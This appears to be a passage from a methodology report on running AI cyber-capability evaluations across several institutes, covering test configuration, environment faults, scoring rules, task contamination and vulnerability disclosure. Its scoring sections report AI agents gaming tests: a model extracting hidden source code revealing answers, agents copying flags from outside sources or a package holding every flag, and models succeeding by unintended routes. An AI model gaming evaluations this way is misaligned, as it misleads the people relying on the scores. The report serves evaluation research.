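Partners can exchange tasks in an existing format. UK AISI has released Inspect Cyber, an open-source extension of Inspect, its general evaluation software. Teams building cyber tests had kept rewriting the same setup code, which made their work hard to share and reproduce, according to UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber*. The institute has used the package for simple capture-the-flag tasks and for ranges that simulate company networks and critical infrastructure.

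A task needs two configuration files, according to Inspect Cyber's *Evaluation Configuration*. The first, eval.yaml, gives the task's name, the files to copy onto the machines, a setup script and the correct flag. It also defines one or more variants of the task, which might differ in their prompt or in how well the target is protected. The second, usually called compose.yaml when the sandbox uses Docker, describes the machines and the network between them. A basic task has one machine for the agent and one for the victim.

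The task's owner puts both files in a folder with the instructions for building the victim machine, any other materials and a solution script. Inspect Cyber's *Project Structure* recommends a standard layout so that other teams can find everything. The receiving site builds the machines. Inspect then starts the sandbox, copies in the files, runs the setup script and gives the agent its prompt. When the agent submits an answer, the software compares it with the flag.

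The solution script lets a site check the task before it spends money on a model. A function called verify_solutions runs the script inside the sandbox and scores the result in the normal way. Anything less than a perfect score suggests a fault. Inspect Cyber's *Configuration Validation* reports that a change in Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, once made many tasks impossible to solve. Without the check, evaluators would have recorded the failures as limits of the model.

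The package does not fix everything in the table. A site chooses the model, sampling settings and agent when it starts a run, so the protocol must include the exact command. Machine images can also change. The documentation's example builds the agent's machine from "ubuntu:latest", a label for whichever version the publisher currently marks as the latest. Two sites that built it months apart could get different machines. To prevent this, the task owner could distribute finished images and identify each by its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anything in the image does.

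The example doesn't set memory or processor limits, which can matter as much as the software. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings, keeping the agent and tasks the same. In the strictest setting, the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended resources, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With no cap, 0.5% failed for that reason, and the overall score was 6 points higher.

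Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra memory mainly prevented crashes, and the score hardly changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because the extra memory made the test easier by letting the model use approaches that needed it.

Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of computing power and a higher maximum for each task, close enough together that the score is about the same at both. Terminal-Bench used this method to recalibrate version 4.0 and reports fewer timeouts and errors. These were not cyber tests, and the effect on SWE-bench was smaller, about 1.5 points. But cracking passwords or scanning large programs during an attack can also need a lot of computing power, so partners should expect a similar problem.

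### What three institutes learned from a common baseline

The cyber strand of the 2025 joint testing exercise is the best-documented attempt to run AI cyber tests at several institutes from a common starting point. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models on the 40 tasks of the Cybench benchmark and the 79 easier tasks of Intercode. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the results, referring to the models as Model E and Model F.

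For the baseline, the institutes set the temperature to 0.7 and gave each model ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running Bash commands and Python programs. Each institute then changed different settings, one at a time. Between them they tried four other temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15, a limit of 5 million tokens, two alternative prompts, and scaffolds without the Bash or Python tools. The prompt tests used a separate baseline at temperature 1.0.

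The exercise's main aim was to improve testing methods, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It was never meant to rank the models, which are now old. The Australian team alone drew on researchers from five organisations, so a single partner may have several teams that need to follow the protocol.

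**Temperature** had the clearest effect, but Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about which model it affected. In their analysis, Model E did worse at higher temperatures and Model F's success rate did not change. Their key findings say the reverse, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the work, repeats that version. The detailed results support the analysis. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while the number of different tool commands it tried more than doubled. Seah and colleagues probably swapped the labels in the key findings.

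Even with the labels corrected, the result doesn't show that Model F is inherently less sensitive to temperature, because the two models had different sampling settings. Model F could choose only from the 64 most likely tokens (a top_k of 64), and only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability (a top_p of 0.95). Model E had neither limit (a top_p of 1 and no top_k). Seah and colleagues suggest that these limits kept Model F from choosing very unlikely tokens at high temperatures. The institutes had fixed one sampling setting but let the others differ, so they could not separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the model. The same problem could arise between sites if a protocol lists only the temperature.

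Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and Models E and F both gained little beyond 1 million tokens. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself, and more tokens did not help. Model F reached the limit in only 19% of its failures because it often used a tool that let it give up.

The institutes estimated the effect of lower token limits without running the tests again. They recorded how many tokens each successful attempt had used, and counted it as a success only under limits at least that high. Partners could use this method to compare sites that had different limits, provided the model would have behaved the same way under a lower limit. However, they should not copy the 2.5 million limit, because AISI's later results with GPT-5.5 show that a stronger model can benefit from a higher one. Seah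 and colleagues recommend running a comparable model first and setting the limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping.

**Number of attempts.** The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts but little more by the tenth. This is expected when estimating how good a model is at cyber tasks in general, because extra attempts can't make up for a small number of tasks. When two sites are compared on the same tasks, however, chance variation comes mainly from the attempts. With five attempts at each of Intercode's 79 tasks, two identical sites could differ by up to about 7 percentage points through chance (a 95% range). With ten attempts, they could differ by about 5. Partners who want to detect site effects should therefore run more attempts than a single evaluator might need.

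Removing either the Bash or the Python tool lowered scores slightly, but the overall statistical analysis found no significant effect. Both programs were still installed on the machine, so the models could run Python from Bash, or Bash from Python. However, without the Python tool, Model E's token use on Intercode rose by 604 million and Model F's by 372 million, which Seah and colleagues give as increases of 13 and 120 times. A site with a missing tool could therefore report a normal-looking score, and the partners would notice the fault only if they also compared token use.

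**Prompts.** The two alternative prompts asked the models to reason in more explicit steps, and one included a worked example. Neither helped. Model E's Intercode score fell from 67.5% to about 62% with either prompt, while Model F's fell from 56.5% to 55.6% with one and 50.8% with the other. These differences were not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that prompts don't matter, because the institutes had time to try only two alternatives and Seah and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals are wide.

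The exercise revealed less about differences between the institutes. The statistical model that Seah and colleagues preferred had terms for the AI model, the benchmark and the settings, but none for the site. Because each institute varied different settings, a fault at one of them could have been mistaken for the effect of the settings it varied. A future exercise could avoid this by having at least two sites test each change.

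### Telling a broken environment from a weak model

Some attempts failed because of problems in the test environment. To estimate how many, the institutes searched the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout". They found signs of a fault in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's.

Both models failed Intercode's task 7 on all ten attempts. The task required a file from the internet, and the agent's machine could not find the address, although the file opened normally in a web browser. In task 79, the prompt called a file encrypt.txt when its real name was encrypt.py. Seah and colleagues blame this mistake for four failures in ten attempts. The task was still solvable because the agent could have found the right file by listing the folder's contents, but the score partly measured how well a model handled a wrong filename.

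The percentages are only a rough guide to how many failures the environment caused. A phrase like "Timeout" may appear because the network is down or because the model started a calculation that was too slow. This may partly explain why Model F's rate was three times Model E's on the same tasks. The institutes also had a language model scan the transcripts, and it flagged problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks but very few of the easy ones. Someone would have to read the transcripts to tell whether missing access made those tasks hard or whether models that were already stuck went online for help.

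Suppose a model solves 46% of attempts at a site that works properly. At another site, a network fault blocks 30% of attempts, regardless of whether the model would have succeeded. The second site will measure a success rate of 0.46 × 0.70, or about 32%. This 14-point gap is larger than the 11-point gap between Models E and F on Intercode in the prompt tests' baseline. Anyone who saw only the two scores might conclude that the sites had tested different models.

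If the second site knows which attempts the fault blocked, it can exclude them and recover the correct success rate, since 0.32 ÷ 0.70 is about 0.46. But this only works if the fault was unrelated to task difficulty. If the model would have failed every blocked attempt, its true rate is 32%, and if it would have succeeded at all of them, the rate is 62%. It is safer to fix the fault and repeat the blocked attempts.

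Excluding only the failures that show signs of a fault would be worse, because it can only raise the score. As a rough illustration, removing the failures flagged by a keyword search, 13% of Model E's and 40% of Model F's, would change their Intercode scores from 67.5% and 56.5% to about 70% and 68%, eliminating most of the gap between them. The protocol should define faults without reference to the outcome and apply the same rule to successful attempts.

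### Deciding what counts as a success

Partners have to decide how to combine the results of repeated attempts, even for capture-the-flag tasks, which a program can score. Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* describes a test whose creators gave the model ten attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if at least one succeeded. But if a user of the Inspect version changes only the number of attempts, the software reports the average result.

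The two rules can give very different results. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its average score will be about 10%, but its chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts is 65%. In the joint exercise, about half of the Intercode tasks had both successes and failures (39 of 79 for Model E and 45 for Model F), so the choice of rule would have mattered a great deal. Either rule can be reasonable, but every site needs to use the same one. The average shows how reliable a model is, while the best of ten may be more relevant if an attacker can keep trying.

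Partners also have to decide how to score a model that gets the required result by an unintended method. On the CVE-Bench benchmark, models must attack a server through a specified vulnerability. CAISI found that several models had produced the required effect without using that vulnerability, for example by overloading the server. The automatic scorer counted these attempts as successes. CAISI has since added a rule to the prompt that such attempts count as failures. Another evaluator might reasonably have accepted them as evidence of capability, though not of the particular skill the task was meant to test, because a real attacker would not care which weakness they used.

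METR (2026) shows how much a rule like this can change a result. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent scaffold. METR counts exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids as cheating. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

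| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Three sites scoring the same transcripts could have reported these three different estimates. METR does not consider any of them robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Agreeing on a scoring rule would have stopped partners from mistaking a difference in scoring for a difference in the model, though it would not have solved these problems.

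CAISI suggests discarding attempts that break the rules when they are rare, and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. METR's figures show that partners need to choose between these rules before they see the results. Counting cheating as failure is probably the better main rule for a federated evaluation, because discarding attempts leaves each site with a different set of data. But an agent that breaks into the scoring system has also demonstrated a cyber skill, so sites should label these attempts and report them separately. The coordinator can then recalculate the score under another rule.

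METR also believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. Even two sites that score cheating the same way could get different results if one states the rules more clearly.

### Admitting a new site

A site should have to show that it can run the test correctly before its results count. No published cyber evaluation appears to have used a full admission procedure, but partners could build one from existing tools and practices.

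The new site would first install the task packages from the coordinator's images and check that their hashes match. It would then record its hardware, software versions and resource limits. If the site can't follow part of the protocol, it should say so at this stage. Inspect Evals' *CyberGym* similarly documents a reimplemented cyber benchmark, giving the original result for GPT-4.1 (9.4%) and listing differences in the new setup, such as the agent's lack of internet access.

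The site would then run known-answer tasks, for which the partners already know the correct result. Inspect Cyber's solution scripts can provide these. A script should follow the same route as an agent, without inside knowledge. A script for task 7 that came with the missing file already downloaded, for example, would have passed without revealing the network fault. The site should also test things that are supposed to fail, such as checking that an agent that submits nothing scores zero and that blocked websites are unreachable. Finally, the site should search the agent's machine for the flag, since CAISI once found that agents had discovered a Cybench flag in a configuration file.

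The new site then does a reference run, testing a model that an established site has already tested with the same tasks and settings. An open-weight model would be best, because both sites can keep an identical copy. The partners should decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept. With ten attempts at each of Intercode's 79 tasks, a gap of more than about 5 points would justify an investigation. The 14-point difference caused by the fault in the earlier example would be obvious, but a 2-point difference could easily be chance.

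The reference model also has to be good enough at the tasks for faults to show in its results. Models E and F succeeded in only about 10% of attempts on Cybench. A fault that blocked 30% of attempts would have reduced this to 7%, and with ten attempts per task the partners could not have distinguished that drop from chance. Tasks that the model almost always solves are the most useful, because repeated failures on them at the new site are a clear warning. The partners should compare results task by task, along with token use, running time and error messages.

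If the site fails a check, it should find the cause, fix it and repeat the whole procedure, since one repair can break something else. It should not adjust its settings just to make the score match, because two faults can cancel each other out. A site can also match the reference site because both have the same fault. The misnamed file in task 79 would have produced the same failures everywhere, so someone still has to read a sample of transcripts from each task.

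Once the site passes, the coordinator freezes the setup. Any later change to a prompt, image or scoring script should go to every site with a new version number, and each site should repeat the affected checks. For a closed model, the developer also has to promise not to change the version or its safeguards during testing. Some things will still vary. Anthropic has noticed that scores seem to change with the time of day, perhaps because its service responds more slowly when it is busy, though it has not measured the effect. Sites can reduce this variation by spreading their runs over several days and repeating a few known-answer tasks at the beginning and end of each batch. If those tasks start to fail, the site should stop testing until it finds out why.

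## Deciding what partners share and what they withhold

To run a test, a site needs the task package, which usually contains the answers. The machine images may hold the flag, and the solution script shows how to reach it. Partners therefore have to decide who may see each part of an evaluation before they send anything out. Sharing too much can spoil the tasks or give an attacker a working exploit, but nobody else can judge whether the score is meaningful if partners share too little.

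### Three reasons to withhold

Keeping a task private delays contamination, and the owner can write a new task to replace a contaminated one. Once the owner retires a task, contamination is no longer a reason to withhold it.

Attackers can misuse an exploit for real software. Replacing the evaluation task does not prevent this, because the flaw is still in the software. The exploit becomes much less dangerous once users have installed a fix for the flaw.

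**Commercial or national secrecy.** An unreleased model, a security firm's test suite or a replica of a government network can stay sensitive for years, regardless of changes to the tasks or the software. To protect these assets, partners have to rely on contracts, strict access limits or technical measures.

An owner that wants something withheld should state which reason applies and what would end the restriction. Otherwise it could cite security to avoid criticism of a badly built test.

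### A default for each artefact

The defaults below are a proposal. No published cyber evaluation appears to have set out a full list of this kind.

| Artefact | Who needs it | Harm if it gets out | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task descriptions | Sites that run the task | Contamination | Partners that run the task; a summary and a few samples for the public |
| Flags and solutions | The scoring software, and whoever checks that the task works | Spoils the task at once; may be a working exploit | Owner, named reviewers and one named checker at each site |
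| Machine images | Sites that run the task | Usually reveals the flag and the weakness | Partners that run the task |
| Agent scaffold | Every site, and anyone who wants to repeat the test | Little contamination, but a strong scaffold also helps attackers | Public if it is a standard tool, otherwise all partners |
| Transcripts | Partners that check the scoring or study failures | Reveals the task, the route to the solution and sometimes an exploit | Partners that may see the task; named reviewers only if there is an unfixed flaw |
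| Model identity | Everyone who uses the result | Commercial harm before release | Public when the result is |
| Model access details, such as keys | Sites that run the model | Lets outsiders use a model without safeguards | Those sites only |
| Per-task results | The coordinator, and sites comparing their runs | Helps a developer tune a model to the test | All partners except the developer, until the tasks retire |
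| Total scores | Everyone | Little, unless the developer collects many | Public |
| Newly found vulnerabilities | The software's maintainers | Attacks on real users | Finder, coordinator and maintainers until there is a fix |

A site that has a machine image can usually extract the flag from it, so sending the image also sends the answer. The owner can limit the damage by putting a different flag in each site's copy. If a flag later appears on a website or in a model's output, the partners will know whose copy leaked.

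Transcripts are the hardest material to set access rules for. Partners need them to check tests they did not run, but a transcript reveals nearly everything about the task. It may also contain the model's reasoning, which some developers treat as a trade secret. Sharing transcripts only with partners already allowed to see the task avoids most new exposure.

Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* points out that systems built for testing also make it easier for capable attackers to probe complex software. Sharing scaffolds therefore carries some risk, even though they look relatively harmless.

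The 2025 joint exercise withheld the names of its two models. That was reasonable for a study of testing methods, but someone deciding whether to release or buy a model can't use a score labelled only "Model E".

For the benchmark *MobileCybench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for vulnerabilities in 13 Android applications. They scored the agents with 495 probes, programs that check whether an attack has broken a particular security rule, such as the rule that no other app may change the phone's recorded location. The team released the test software, the applications and all the probes. It withheld the agents' exploits and logs, and said it would release most of the known flaws it used for checking only as fixes for them shipped.

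Publishing the probes but withholding the logs addresses misuse but accepts the risk of contamination, since future models can train on the probes. That risk may be acceptable here, because a probe describes a rule and not a way to break it. But outsiders can't check the team's interpretation of the logs. A federated evaluation could improve on this by letting named reviewers see them.

### How much value public tasks have lost

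*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared results on old and new capture-the-flag tasks. The old tasks came from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection of competition tasks from 2017 to 2023. The new ones came from five competitions in progress, so no solutions were available yet. Three models, each run in two agent scaffolds, solved 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the new ones.

Contamination is a plausible explanation, but the new tasks may also have been harder. A public rating of the competitions suggests they were broadly similar in difficulty, though it is a crude measure of individual tasks. Lee and colleagues call their analysis suggestive. The models were also old by 2026 standards (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash). When the researchers told two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the tasks, the models' combined success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. With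 360 results in each group, the drop could be due to chance, and the instruction may also have discouraged legitimate reasoning.

The evidence that agents look answers up is clearer. When the researchers gave one agent a web search tool, its success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. They found 71 cases of cheating in the logs, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source. In one case, it installed the benchmark's public software package, which contained every flag, and printed the one it needed.

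Models seem to recall flags from memory much less often. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on four widely used benchmarks. In 127 attempts, the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in the target system's output. Human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 of these flags and recalled only nine. However, this method would miss a model that had memorised how to solve a task but not the flag.

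Another way to look for memorisation is to compare vulnerabilities that became public before and after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The results conflict:

- *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro's repairs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, were more often nearly identical to the real fix when that fix predated the cutoff.
- *CVE-Factory* (2026) also found worse performance on newer vulnerabilities, but attributes it mainly to the models' familiarity with older versions of the code.
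- *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) found no clear effect when an agent had to reproduce 100 kernel bugs. With 58 bugs before the cutoff and 42 after, though, it could easily have missed a difference of less than about 20 percentage points.
- *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of the stages of an intrusion, found no consistent advantage for older vulnerabilities.

A model that knows a popular program's code well is also better at attacking that program in real life, so familiarity with the code is only partly a testing error. It becomes a problem when evaluators use the score to predict how the model would do against software it has never seen. The evidence supports treating public tasks with suspicion, but not applying a standard discount to their scores. How much familiarity raises a score probably depends on the type of task and on whether the agent can search the web.

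### Keeping tasks fresh

The simplest protection is to keep the task set private, but it doesn't stay private forever. Every site that receives a copy could leak it, and the developer of a closed model may see it during the test. Any agreement with the developer should forbid training on the test traffic or keeping it longer than necessary.

Owners can also add a canary string, a unique random sequence of characters, to every file in the task package. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has probably trained on the files. But a canary keeps files out of training data only if developers search for it, and someone who publishes a solution in their own words will leave it out.

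Another option is to change the answer on each attempt. The benchmark in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) requires the agent, for example, to read eight bytes from a randomly chosen memory address. An old exploit may show the agent where the weakness is, but it won't contain those bytes. For capture-the-flag tasks, generating a new flag for every attempt would take little effort and would make copied or memorised flags useless.

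Evaluators can also alter the task. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) generated 23 variants of each of 16 public Python tasks, keeping the original weakness. Renaming variables and functions made little difference to the 13 model configurations they tested. Adding several kinds of useless code at once reduced the average score to 64%, and running the program through a tool that disguises code reduced it to between 23% and 29%. These drops don't prove that the models had memorised the originals, because disguised code is harder for anyone to read. The variants also keep the original solution method, so they offer little protection against a model that remembers it.

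The most thorough remedy is rotation, which means regularly replacing old tasks with new ones. Lee and colleagues propose using live hacking competitions as a steady source of new tasks. Their software lets several agents share one team account, hides each agent's progress from the others and submits only the first correct flag, to avoid distorting the competition. But each competition happens only once, so the researchers couldn't repeat the runs often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals.

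Rotating private tasks also makes scores from different years hard to compare. Partners could keep some of these tasks for several rounds and replace the rest, then use the kept tasks to check whether the new ones are harder.

For tasks that are already public, evaluators can report a separate score for those published after the model's cutoff. *JavaVulBench* (2026) does this for each model it tests. However, this method can leave few tasks to score. In the kernel exploit benchmark, only three of the 40 vulnerabilities came after the cutoff of any model that could be classified.

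### How scores reveal the test

A developer that never sees the tasks can still learn something from the results. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If there are N possible results, one result reveals at most log₂ N bits.

| What the developer receives after a run of 40 tasks | Possible results | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on each task | 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion | 40 bits |
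| A score for each of four groups of ten tasks | 11⁴ = 14,641 | 13.8 bits |
| The total score | 41 (from 0 to 40) | 5.4 bits |
| Whether the total is above a threshold | 2 | 1 bit |

These are upper limits, because a result the developer could have predicted reveals less, and similar versions of a model will produce similar results. Repeated attempts raise the limits. If each task gets ten attempts and the developer learns the number of successes on each, a run can reveal up to 138 bits.

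A developer can't reconstruct a long random flag from pass/fail results, but if it gets a result for each task, it can change one part of its training, resubmit the model and see which tasks change from fail to pass. After a few rounds, it will have a good idea of which skills the test rewards, especially if the tasks have descriptive names. It could then train for those skills and raise the score without making the model much better at cyber work in general. A developer that wants to stay below a danger threshold could instead weaken only the skills the test covers.

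Total scores are safer to share, but they still let a developer choose the luckiest result. Suppose a developer has 20 equally capable versions of a model, each with an independent 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks. If each version takes the test once, the best score will be about 65% on average and the worst about 35%. The developer could report either one without having learned anything about the tasks. If it tested the chosen version again, the score would probably be closer to 50%.

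The partners can reduce both problems by giving the developer only total scores and limiting how many versions it may submit. They should also record every submission. For an important decision, they could keep a second set of tasks to use only once, on the final version. Per-task results should still go to the coordinator and the sites, which need them to find faults, and the partners can publish these results once they retire the tasks.

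Limits on scores don't help much if the developer can read the tasks as they pass through its servers. They are most useful when the model runs elsewhere or when technical protection hides the tasks from the developer.

### When a success is an unpatched flaw

Tests on real software avoid known solutions, but a successful attack may reveal a flaw that puts other people at risk. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark of such tests, with targets that include physical phones, routers, databases and widely used software, all with their normal defences in place. Nobody plants a vulnerability or tells the model where to look. The model gets a starting position and a goal, such as reading a phone's contacts, and a hidden value in the system confirms whether it has succeeded.

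In one challenge, a model combined several vulnerabilities to reach private information on a mobile device. Irregular reports that its first findings are going through responsible disclosure, the practice of telling a product's maker about a flaw privately before publishing it. The company has promised a fuller report on the process. Earlier, in December 2025, Irregular reported that its tests had found three previously unknown flaws in the programs Soft Serve and QuickJS, which the maintainers had since patched.

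Even the transcript of a failed attempt can be sensitive. Irregular installs an app with a distinctive name on some test phones. A web browser shouldn't be able to detect the phone's other apps, so if a model attacking through the browser mentions that name in its reasoning, it has probably found a new flaw, even if it never reaches the goal. Sites that test on real software should therefore restrict all transcripts until someone has checked them.

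The partners should agree on an order of disclosure before testing starts. One workable order would be:

1. The site limits the transcript to a few named people and reproduces the attack on a clean copy of the system.
2. It informs the coordinator, who checks whether another site has already found the same flaw.
3. One of them reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers, with enough detail to reproduce it, and agrees a deadline.
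4. The other partners learn that a serious flaw exists and when the deadline ends, but not how to exploit it.
5. The partners publish the details once there is a fix and users have had time to install it. If the deadline passes first, they publish only what users need to protect themselves, unless the flaw is already widely known.

Checking for duplicates matters because different agents often find the same flaws. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, three vulnerabilities accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. Without a coordinator, a small team of maintainers could receive the same report from every site. Zhang and colleagues identified duplicates by replaying each attack against versions of the software with and without a given fix. If the attack worked only on the version without the fix, they knew it had used the flaw that the fix repaired.

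If the flaw affects many companies, or the site can't reach the maintainers, a national body can help. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) collects reports of software flaws and passes them to JPCERT/CC, which contacts the companies concerned. According to IPA, the scheme also coordinates the date of the public announcement.

The developer of a closed model may already have the exploit in its server logs, so the agreement should require it to keep the same confidentiality. Intelligence agencies may prefer to leave a flaw unfixed so that they can use it. The agreement should forbid this, because companies will not lend their products for testing if the results could be used to attack their customers.

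Partners can publish some information about a vulnerability before it is fixed. *Upcoming Advisories*, from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that acquires vulnerabilities from researchers, lists the affected company, the severity, the date of the report and the deadline (120 days in recent entries), but not the flaw. For an evaluation report, the number and severity of the findings would often be enough. Naming a product might show an attacker where to look if it has only a few thousand lines of code.

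Maintainers may not be able to fix flaws as fast as partners report them. Six weeks after Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to search for flaws, the company and its partners had found more than 23,000 flaws in open-source projects, according to Risky Bulletin. They had confirmed more than 1,500 serious ones, but fewer than 100 had patches. Of the 23 flaws that Zhang and colleagues reported, maintainers had confirmed 12 and patched seven. Partners should budget for helping with fixes as well as reporting flaws, and be ready to extend a deadline when volunteers are making progress.

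Disclosing a flaw also makes the task less useful for later tests. A later model may recall the published flaw, and the current version of the software becomes harder to attack once the maker fixes it. Irregular handles this with snapshots, which record the exact systems, settings and scoring rules used at a particular time. It considers two models comparable only if they ran on the same snapshot at the same time. In a federated evaluation, every site should therefore run the same snapshot in the same period. Otherwise, one site's report could make the test harder for the next. Partners should not delay a report until all the sites have finished, because protecting the software's users should come first.

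### Can anyone trust a secret test?

Critics of secret tests argue that outsiders can't find mistakes in tasks they can't see. Such mistakes could survive for years in a private test, and they are common in public benchmarks. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later audit of CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, found faults in how it judged success. When the auditors closed off one unintended route, reported success rates fell by 10%, and the maintainers released corrected versions. Lee and colleagues found 26 tasks in NYU CTF Bench that needed changes, including nine with missing files. Honarvar and colleagues found and reported an error in the official solution to an Intercode task.

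The people who build a private test can check it themselves, and have good reasons to, but readers have to take their word for it. Irregular attributes the trust in its private evaluations to the expertise of the people who make them. That expertise is relevant evidence, but it doesn't let a developer with a bad score, or a government worried about a good one, find out whether a particular task was fair.

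Defenders of secrecy argue that a public test soon stops measuring what it was built to measure. An auditor can correct a faulty scoring script, but nobody can remove the solutions from models that have already trained on them. Publishing everything would therefore solve the problem of trust but make the results unreliable. Some tasks would also help attackers if published.

As a compromise, the task owner can let named reviewers inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewers should work for neither the task owner nor the developer, and the other partners should have a say in choosing them. They would run the solutions, try to earn points by unintended methods, read a sample of transcripts and check that the tasks measure the stated skills. They would then publish a signed statement describing what they examined, which faults they found and whether the owner fixed them.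 The agreement should protect the contents of the tasks but leave the reviewers free to say that the test is bad.

The National Cyber Security Centre helped to review AISI's Zero Energy range, but the range still had a misconfigured router. A few reviewers will miss problems that hundreds of users would notice, and it may be hard to find experts who have the right skills but no ties to a developer. For classified tasks, reviewers would also need security clearance.

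Even so, reviewers are probably the best option for a task set still in use. Partners can supplement the reviewers' work by publishing a few sample tasks at the start and releasing the rest once they retire them, except for any that still pose a risk. Outsiders could then check past results, and owners would know that their mistakes would eventually become public. Purely public benchmarks would still be useful for admitting new sites and finding faults, where it matters less whether a model has already seen the tasks.

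### What developers already share with each other

AI developers have a private channel that could carry some of this information. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three types of information. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes these as vulnerabilities in AI models, such as jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's safeguards); threats, including attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and "capabilities of concern", which include offensive cyber capabilities.

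The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared jailbreak collections and improved safety protocols, among other things. The forum set up legal and technical arrangements to keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. It has also used the sharing agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for cyber security and biology requests that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. It planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other AI companies, and to build further channels to governments where needed.

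The arrangement was still in use in June 2026, when the forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, mentioned the private channel in his testimony (Meserole, 2026). He also noted that the forum publishes some information on its website. Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes informal, voluntary briefings for governments, in which a developer might report a new capability or early results from its own tests.

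A developer could use this channel to warn others that a model had crossed a cyber threshold, or to pass on a jailbreak that a federated test had exposed. But the channel can't replace an evaluation agreement, because the published categories don't commit members to share test tasks, transcripts or comparable scores, and government institutes and independent evaluators are not parties to the sharing agreement. The update also gives no figures on how much members shared, so outsiders can't judge how well the channel works. The legal groundwork may be its most useful contribution, since rival developers in a federated evaluation would face the same concerns about competition law and trade secrets.

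### The least a reader needs to know

Partners can keep their tasks secret and still tell readers enough to judge a score. At a minimum, the public report should give:

- the model's exact version, the state of its safeguards and the dates of the runs
- the number and types of tasks, whether they were public, and how many predated the model's knowledge cutoff
- the number of attempts, the token and time limits, the tools and the level of internet access
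- the scoring rule, the uncertainty in the score, and the number of runs the partners excluded and why
- who wrote the tasks, who ran them, who paid, and whether the developer could see the tasks or the traffic
- how many versions of the model the developer had already submitted to the same test
- who reviewed the tasks and which known faults remain
- what the partners withheld, for which reason and until when.

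A report that a model solved 24 of 40 tasks is good evidence of what it can do on similar tasks if the tasks were new and private, the agent had no access to outside solutions, and the developer submitted only one version. The same score would mean very little if the tasks had been online for three years, the agent could search the web, and the developer had chosen the best of 20 versions.

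## Testing when neither the model nor the tasks can be handed over

Rules about who may see each artefact do not settle how to run the model on the tasks when neither can be handed over. A developer is unlikely to send an outside evaluator the weights of an unreleased model (the numbers that training produced), since anyone who copied them would have the model. The evaluator may be just as unwilling to show the developer its private tasks. Someone who has to act on the score may trust neither of them, because the developer could have supplied a different model and the evaluator could have misreported the result. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that, to their knowledge, no outside evaluator has received unprotected frontier weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

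### What each party still sees

Partners can use remote access, a neutral host, a trusted execution environment or cryptography.

| Approach | What the developer sees | What the task owner sees | What a reader of the score has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access with a promise not to keep data | Every prompt and reply | The replies, but not the weights | The developer and the task owner |
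| Neutral host | Whatever the host releases | Whatever the host releases | The host, which sees everything |
| Trusted execution environment | The agreed output | The agreed output | The chip maker, the software and whoever can touch the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The tasks | The answers and a proof, but not the weights | The mathematics and the software that implements it |
| Computation on encrypted data | Encrypted tasks and answers | The answers, but not the weights | The developer, unless it also supplies a proof |

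Remote access is inexpensive and suits agents well, since commands and tool results can pass back and forth throughout the test. The developer has legal and commercial reasons to delete the data as promised, but the evaluator can't check that it did. Trask and colleagues also warn that tasks could still leak into later training by accident.

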